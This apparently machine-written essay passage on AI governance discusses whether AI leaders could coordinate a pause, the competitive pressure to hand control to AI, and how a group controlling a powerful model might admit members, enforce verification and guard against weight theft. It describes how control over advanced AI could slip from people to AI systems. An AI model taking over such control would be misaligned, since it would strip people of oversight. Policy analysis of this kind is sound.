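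Rejecting AI guarantors would not by itself keep people in charge. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Ball imagines a company whose AI does almost everything better than people can. Its managers only slow it down, so competition gives them a strong incentive to step aside. A country might face the same pressure from its rivals. Members who wanted to keep humans in control would therefore need an enforceable agreement, and they would have to decide how far to trust AI to enforce it. thezvi concludes that every alternative to a handover is unstable or worse, except not building superintelligent AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* takes a middle position, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Like a ban, those limits would need verification.

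### Whether a few leaders could simply agree

In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) doubts that a pause would be as hard to arrange as people assume. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk, and they all run companies that are building it. She asks what would stop them if they talked and decided to pause together, and why they could not work out verification or offer China's leader something he wants.

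Amodei answers that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This argument long predates today's companies. Tomasik quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. They agreed that their government would not prevent the creation of advanced AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to create it.

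Which side is right depends on how leaders rank the possible results. Suppose a leader values a joint pause at 10, a race at 4, and pausing while the rival races at 0. If racing while the rival pauses is worth 7, because winning is still dangerous, the leader does better to pause when the rival is more than about 57% likely to pause too. If it is worth 12, the leader does better to race whatever the rival does. Grace's proposal assumes something like the first case, where better verification could be enough to bring about a pause. In the second case, members also need penalties large enough to make racing alone less attractive than a joint pause.

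Events since her post in April support both views. When Amodei called for slower progress in September, Altman agreed publicly within an hour. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, and Anthropic later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. This shows that leaders can accept delays, but the companies made these decisions separately, and OpenAI complained of a "real competitive cost". The dialogue that the United States and China agreed to hold lets their governments discuss limits but doesn't give them a way to verify compliance.

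Grace may be right, but her deal is easy because so few people would have to agree to it. Five people can settle a matter informally, and they could use the same contacts to divide up the market or exclude newcomers. Forethought lists collusion by AI companies against the rest of society as one of the harms of better coordination. A pause negotiated by a handful of leaders might give everyone else time to claim a say, but those leaders would remain in control in the meantime.

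### Adding members before or after enforcement

A group has good reasons to put security controls and monitoring in place before it adds members. If it expands before it can enforce its rules, it admits people it cannot watch. Each new member could steal the model weights or be bribed, and adds a vote that must be won before the group can adopt an inspection system. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a single newcomer can also destabilise a group that was previously safe.

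However, founders who wait to admit others may never do so. Outsiders can bargain for a share of control only while the founders still need them, and founders with both a decisive lead and a working system of enforcement could use that system against the people they promised to admit. The Baruch Plan failed partly because of a similar dispute over who had to give something up first.

The Center on Long-Term Risk article gives another reason to start early. Developers have less to argue about while they do not know which arrangement would favour them. Once they can predict who will gain from each rule, they will contest every one. Reaching an early agreement also takes time, which is why Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down later, when it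 matters more.

It is probably better to admit members early but give them power in stages. New members could begin with inspection rights and a share of the key needed for a few acts, such as expelling a member or changing the model's instructions, but no copy of the weights. The group could extend their powers once its inspectors had caught staged breaches quickly enough to stop them. It should also admit several members at once if adding them one at a time would make an existing member easy to expel.

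The founders would still have to keep to the timetable. One way to hold them to it is to make the system stop on a fixed date unless the new members also sign, so the founders would lose their own access if they delayed. But this safeguard would have to work on machines in the founders' own buildings, and researchers with physical access to ordinary servers have already broken protections of the kind it would need.
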